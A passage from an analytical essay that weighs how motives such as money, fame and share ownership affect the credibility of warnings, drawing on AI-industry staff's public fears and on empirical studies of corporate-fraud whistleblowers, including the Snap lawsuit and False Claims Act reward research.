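Even a 50% chance that the three share one view removes most of the value of the second and third opinions. In the last row, their agreement adds nothing, because the company would employ alarmed experts in either case. Marks's remark about seniority has the same problem. Senior staff may be more concerned because they know more, or because they joined when Anthropic was smaller and attracted mainly people who were already worried.

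Colleagues' agreement is much better evidence for Coxon's other claim, that people building AI privately fear it. That claim is about the culture they share, so they are well placed to know whether it is true. The main doubt is whether they held these fears before Coxon spoke or adopted them because his posts were so popular. According to paddo, Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade, in which people reveal views they had been hiding once they see others do so. The record supports this reading for Hubinger and Amodei, who had both worked on the risks of AI before Anthropic existed.

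Judging whether the fear is justified requires evidence from people outside this circle. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. These researchers were a much broader group than Anthropic's staff. But they answered before the recent incidents, and the survey did not limit the risk to ten years as Hubinger did, so the similarity between their 10% and his is weaker support than it looks.

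Newport thinks Anthropic's staff are mistaken to fear superintelligence and that their conduct is outrageous, but he agrees that unsupervised agents with hacking tools will cause serious harm. Because he rejects so much of what they believe, his agreement is more useful evidence than another Anthropic employee's would be, although he too was reacting to the summer's incidents.

The evaluators whom Amodei wants to admit will be only partly independent. He named METR as an example, and Joe Benton and Josh Engels chose to go there after leaving Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR's staff may therefore share many assumptions with the people they are watching. They can partly offset this by publishing enough of their evidence for sceptics such as Newport to check it.

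## Money and the quality of warnings in corporate fraud cases

The AI cases cannot yet show whether people with something to gain give worse warnings, because nobody knows who is right about superintelligence. Corporate fraud is easier to study because employees have been accusing companies of it for decades, some hoping for money or revenge, and courts, regulators and shareholders' lawyers later examined many of the accusations.

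### Anthony Pompliano and Snap

Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, faced one such accusation eight weeks before its shares began trading on 2 March 2017. Anthony Pompliano sued the company on 4 January, alleging that it had misled investors to drive up the value of its offering. He had led Snap's work on user growth for three weeks in 2015 before the company dismissed him, by his account because he had told senior managers that its growth figures were false.

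Snap attacked his motives, with a spokeswoman calling the complaint "totally made up by a disgruntled former employee" (Fortune, 2017). He did have reason to be disgruntled, and Business Insider's *The ex-employee who sued Snapchat for allegedly inflating metrics wants 'whistleblower' protection* reported that he was seeking at least $10 million in damages. He had not chosen to leave, so his exit was not a sacrifice that could show he was sincere. Anyone who judged the complaint by his motives alone would have ignored it.

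The date of Pompliano's lawsuit is weak evidence of his motive. He sued more than a year after his dismissal, and a company will probably pay most to end an embarrassing lawsuit just before it lists. But someone who wanted to warn investors would also have sued before they bought shares. Investors learned little from him because most of the complaint stayed redacted until April, according to Business Insider's *Snapchat says it has 'nothing to hide' from lawsuit*.

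Once the details were public, they supported part of the complaint more than Snap had suggested, but weakened another part. Fortune (2017) pointed out that Snap's prospectus had lowered its daily user figures from before mid-2015 by almost 5%. Some early figures had therefore been too high, though this doesn't show that anyone inflated them on purpose. But people who bought shares in the listing received only the corrected figures, so the old ones can hardly have misled them. Snap's lawyers dismissed the matter as a "minor metrics deviation" and said the allegation was false anyway.

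No court decided the rest, because a federal judge sent the dispute to arbitration in April 2018, according to the docket on PacerMonitor. Snap said it had dismissed Pompliano over his performance, according to Proskauer's *California Federal Court Grants Motion to Compel Arbitration of Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Claim*. Arbitration is usually private, and the docket does not show which side was right about the dismissal.

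Snap later agreed to pay $187.5 million to investors who had sued over the listing, but the settlement did not vindicate Pompliano. The case concerned the damage that Instagram was doing to Snap's growth, according to the investors' lawyers in Kessler Topaz's *Snap’s Investors Reach $187.5 Million Settlement in Securities Fraud Class Action*, and Instagram launched the competing feature in August 2016, the year after Pompliano left. The Justice Department and the SEC also investigated that matter and dropped it in late 2019, according to Business Insider's *Snap says it agreed to a $187.5 million settlement in a lawsuit*. Bloomberg Law's *Snap Inc. Agrees to Settle Investors’ IPO Suit for $155 Million* (2020), on the federal part of the settlement, described a dispute about daily user numbers before the offering, which makes the settlement sound like a vindication of Pompliano.

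Pompliano may therefore have been right about the old figures but wrong about their effect on the listing, and he may or may not have been right about why he lost his job. Calling him disgruntled didn't settle any of these questions. Snap had the records for 2015 and corrected them, which is better evidence about his main claim than anything either side said about his character.

### Who exposes fraud

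For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) collected 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They began with shareholder lawsuits and removed those that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. They then read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each alleged fraud. The cases settled without a verdict, so some may have involved gross negligence or honest mistakes rather than fraud.

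In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's management or board exposed the problem. Employees did so in 17% of these, more than any other group, compared with about 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, accounted for 14.5%, although Dyck and his colleagues inferred most of that figure from unusual trading. Short sellers' higher share than auditors' suggests that people with a financial interest in bad news can still be useful sources.

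The economists used the False Claims Act, an American law, to test whether money encourages employees to report fraud. The law lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15% to 30% of whatever the government recovers. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees have a better chance of a reward than most.

| | Healthcare | Other industries |
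|---|---|---|
| Frauds exposed from outside management and the board | 17 | 135 |
| Exposed by employees | 7 (41%) | 19 (14%) |
| Shareholder suits before screening for weak cases | 30 | 471 |
| Suits screened out as weak | 13 (43%) | 272 (58%) |

Employees exposed a much larger share of healthcare frauds than of frauds in other industries. The difference is unlikely to be chance, and it remained when the economists allowed for each industry's level of regulation and layers of management, but it depends on only seven cases.

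The paper uses the lower half of the table to test whether rewards produce bad accusations. If rewards tempted healthcare workers to invent frauds, a larger share of suits should have been weak in healthcare than in other industries, but the share was smaller. (The paper prints 36.7% for healthcare, but its counts, 13 of 30, give 43%.) This result is reassuring but not strong evidence. With only 30 healthcare suits, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The suits also came from shareholders, whereas the worry is about employees, and a baseless tip that never moved the share price would not appear in the table.

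The individual cases give more evidence about motive. Dyck and colleagues found that, among the employees whose names became public, 29% had sued under the False Claims Act, 29% had brought claims for wrongful dismissal, and 35% may have wanted to avoid legal liability of their own for the fraud. They listed vengeance as a possible benefit for three people.

One of the three was Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy. According to a Wall Street Journal account that the economists summarise, Beatty tried to bet against the company's shares but stopped when he realised this would break insider-trading rules. He then offered his information to a short seller, who did not pay him; to a lawyer for shareholders, who gave him a small consulting contract; and to a newspaper, from which he also wanted money. His pursuit of money made him a highly suspect witness, but the Dynegy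 case passed every filter the economists used to remove weak claims. Beatty could not find another job, left his home town and reported threats.

Carl Vogel's case is closer to a safety resignation. He became chief executive of the telecommunications company ICG, forced it to reveal its misconduct, and resigned within months. Another company hired him as chief executive within a year. The economists saw his actions as an attempt to protect his reputation, and found nothing similar among junior employees. ICG's problems were real enough to pass the same filters, whatever his motive.

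These cases show that people with selfish motives can give accurate warnings, but not how often they do, because the filters removed the false alarms before the economists looked at anyone's motives. If a hundred vengeful trainees had accused honest companies, none of their accusations would be in the sample.

Most employees who spoke up also suffered for it. Of those who were named, 82% said they lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. In ten of the 27 employee cases the whistleblower stayed anonymous, which few people seeking fame would do.

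### Shares and silence

Owning shares may weaken the incentive to speak out that rewards give employees. Most accounting fraud makes a company look more successful than it is, so an employee with stock options gains while the fraud lasts and loses when someone exposes it. OpenAI's 2024 exit terms made silence a condition of keeping equity, but ordinary options could also discourage employees from speaking out, even without such a clause.

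The accounting researchers Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for this effect in 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. They compared the stock options these companies gave ordinary employees with those given at companies that faced no such accusation. Posner (2016), a lawyer, summarises the study's main figures, all as a percentage of the company's shares.

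| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary staff |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during it | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
| Accused companies where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| Accused companies where none did | 2.44% |

Companies seem to have given staff more options while misreporting, and those that gave more were less likely to face an employee whistleblower. In total, employees held options over 3.47% of the shares at companies with an employee whistleblower, compared with 6.14% at companies without one. In Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016), Rajgopal concluded that even a small increase in these incentives can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing.

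That is a causal claim, but the figures show only a correlation. As Posner notes, the researchers called their evidence "circumstantial" because they could not observe why anyone spoke or stayed silent. In a published discussion of their paper, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan agreed and found several of the results puzzling.

Optimism could also explain why employees with options stay silent. Some earlier research suggests that companies pay in options when their employees are too optimistic about the business. Such employees would be slower to suspect fraud, so they might stay silent because they saw nothing wrong, rather than because of the options. An AI engineer with a large holding may also be silent out of optimism.

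*How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes research by Kip Holderness, Adrienna Huffman and Melissa Lewis-Western that supports the idea that options affect how ordinary staff behave. The researchers found that companies giving ordinary employees more options also did more to flatter their results. These companies used business decisions that ordinary staff can influence, such as lenient credit and overproduction, rather than accounting judgements. The link was weaker where boards were more independent.

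One experiment partly contradicts the idea that shares simply buy silence. For an unfinished draft, *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson asked 211 participants whether they would report a fraud. They varied how soon the participants' options would vest and whether the options were "in the money" (worth more than their purchase price). When vesting was near, people with valuable options were more willing to report than people with worthless ones. When vesting was far off, the order reversed. If that idea were right, people about to collect something valuable should have been the least willing to report.

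The researchers suggest that such people may want to stop the fraud before it destroys the company. They also found a less attractive explanation. Half of the participants who held options said that after discovering the fraud they would sell their stock if they could. Selling before warning anyone would be illegal, but it would remove the conflict between protecting their money and reporting the fraud. Participants' answers in an experiment are weaker evidence than what employees did at 663 companies. But neither Call's data nor the other studies in this group record when real whistleblowers' options vested, so only the experiment tests vesting.

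Anthropic's staff held 1.8 billion options at the listing, roughly 14% of the company at its offer price and more than twice the 6.14% at misreporting companies where nobody spoke up. Yet Hubinger and Marks said publicly, weeks before the expected listing, that they feared what the industry was building. One likely reason is that their employer was saying much the same thing. By contrast, an employee who spoke up about a hidden fraud would contradict the company and hurt its share price.

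### Larger rewards and weaker complaints

The best way to test whether money attracts bad warnings would be to raise the reward for some people and not others, then compare their complaints. Rulings by three American appeals courts in 1994, 2002 and 2007 unintentionally created similar conditions by increasing what whistleblowers could expect to earn, but only in the areas those courts covered. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, examined 5,138 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. They compared changes in the affected areas with changes elsewhere over the same years.

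After the rulings, whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits in the affected districts. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average complaint, which suggests that the new ones were not obviously worthless. The share of cases that the department joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%. By these measures, greed did not fill the courts with the baseless accusations that critics of rewards had predicted.

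However, settlement is an imperfect measure of whether an accusation was true, and a rough calculation suggests that the rulings affected it directly. Suppose that 28 of every 100 suits settled before the rulings, and that there were 107 suits afterwards. If the researchers' 3% means percentage points, as it probably does, 31% of the 107, or 33 suits, then settled. If the rulings had no effect on the original 100, five of the seven additional suits must have settled, a far higher rate than the 28% among the others. It seems more likely that companies also became more willing to settle suits they would once have fought.

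The 1994 decision limited the government's power to interfere in settlements between a whistleblower and a company, and the 2007 decision allowed penalties far larger than the damage done. Either could produce more settlements from the same accusations. The researchers checked whether the government had become more aggressive by looking at suits it brought without a whistleblower, and found much smaller changes in those suits. But that check does not rule out a change in how companies bargained with whistleblowers. The safest conclusion is that larger rewards brought more complaints without making them noticeably worse. It is less certain that larger rewards made complaints better.

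Fewer than 30% of the suits settled, which Dey and colleagues take to mean that most lacked merit or strong enough evidence. In an earlier draft, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) treated the same figure as a reason to worry that rewards trigger many meritless claims. People who might earn a reward are often wrong, or at least unable to prove their case. But nearly all the suits carried the possibility of a reward, so the data do not show that these people are wrong more often than people with nothing to gain.

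The researchers also found that about 25% of suits settled when the employee had first complained inside the company, compared with about 30% when the employee went straight to the authorities. Internal complaints like Alex Turner's at Google are good evidence of sincerity, but at least in the fraud data, they are not evidence that the person is right.

Seniority was also a weak predictor of whether a suit settled. Across all companies, 33% of suits by top managers settled, compared with 25% of those by ordinary staff. Among publicly listed companies the order reversed, with 17% for top managers and 24% for ordinary staff.

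In the same study, the consequences of speaking up look milder than the 82% above suggests. Whistleblowers earned about $6,500 a year less than similar colleagues over the long run, while their expected reward was about $140,000. The researchers calculated that reward by multiplying an 18.5% chance of settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20% share for the whistleblower. On those figures, more than four in five whistleblowers get nothing, and the rest receive about $760,000 on average, typically after about four years. A person who wanted money and understood the odds might well prefer to keep the job.

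Other research on rewards is broadly favourable. Spagnolo and Nyreröd reviewed the evidence in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* and called it "rather encouraging". According to POGO, an American government watchdog, the accounting researcher Jaron Wilde found that whistleblowers' tips tended to concern companies that were more likely to have misreported, though some tips were inconsequential. Chicago Booth describes a study by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee that links reward laws to a lower probability of accounting fraud. *The Inside Track* (2024) reports that many countries now have reward programmes for people who expose financial crime.

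### From fraud to AI warnings

The rules for collecting rewards may keep them from doing much harm to the quality of fraud complaints. A whistleblower under the False Claims Act collects only if the government recovers money, so someone who invents a fraud will probably spend years on a lawsuit for nothing. She must also file in secret, which makes a lawsuit a poor way to get attention. The case stays sealed while the government investigates, usually for about two years, and a court can dismiss it if she talks about it publicly.

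Unlike a payment that depends on proof, fame doesn't require a warning to be correct. Coxon's audience arrived within hours, before anyone could have tested his claims, and he will keep most of any benefit it brought him even if he turns out to be wrong. The fraud studies therefore support trusting people who are paid only if their claims are proved, but they don't show that people who hope for a book contract, a following or a job at a rival organisation are equally reliable.

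Unlike both, shares pay the holder whether or not her warning is accurate. Exposing a fraud nearly always lowers the share price, but a warning about AI might raise it if the advertising theory is right. The silence that Call and his colleagues found at misreporting companies may therefore not appear in the same form at AI companies. Employees with shares are more likely to withhold warnings that would plainly hurt sales, such as a claim that the company has hidden a failed safety test.

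Whether anyone can check a claim matters as much as whether the person making it gains or loses money. An accountant who says that a company booked false sales is describing something that has already happened, and investigators can compare her account with invoices and bank statements. Some AI warnings also describe past events that investigators can check, such as the complaint that OpenAI did not give its superalignment team the computing power it had promised. The fraud research is a reasonable guide to these warnings, and an employee's anger or hope of payment is a poor reason to ignore them.

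Investigators can't check Coxon's forecast about where competition will lead against existing records. Researchers could roughly sort good fraud complaints from bad ones because hundreds of cases had ended in a settlement or a dismissal. Forecasts of human extinction have no comparable record of outcomes, and nobody would survive to score a correct one. The fraud research therefore doesn't show how much weight motive deserves in judging such forecasts.

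None of these researchers measured sincerity. They counted lawsuits, option grants and settlements, and inferred motives from what people stood to gain. A settlement is evidence that the company did something wrong, but not evidence of why the employee complained. Many of the seven in ten whistleblowers whose cases failed probably believed their accusations but could not prove them, so the low success rate does not show how many were lying.

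The research applies most directly to claims that the prospectus misled investors. Posner explains that the SEC pays eligible whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects for breaches of securities law. An Anthropic employee who thought the company had misled investors about a specific safety test could report it and hope to be paid. Her claim would concern a past event, the SEC could demand the records, and she would earn nothing unless the SEC collected a penalty. Her interest in the money would therefore be a weak reason to doubt her, even if she had a lawyer calculate her share before she filed.
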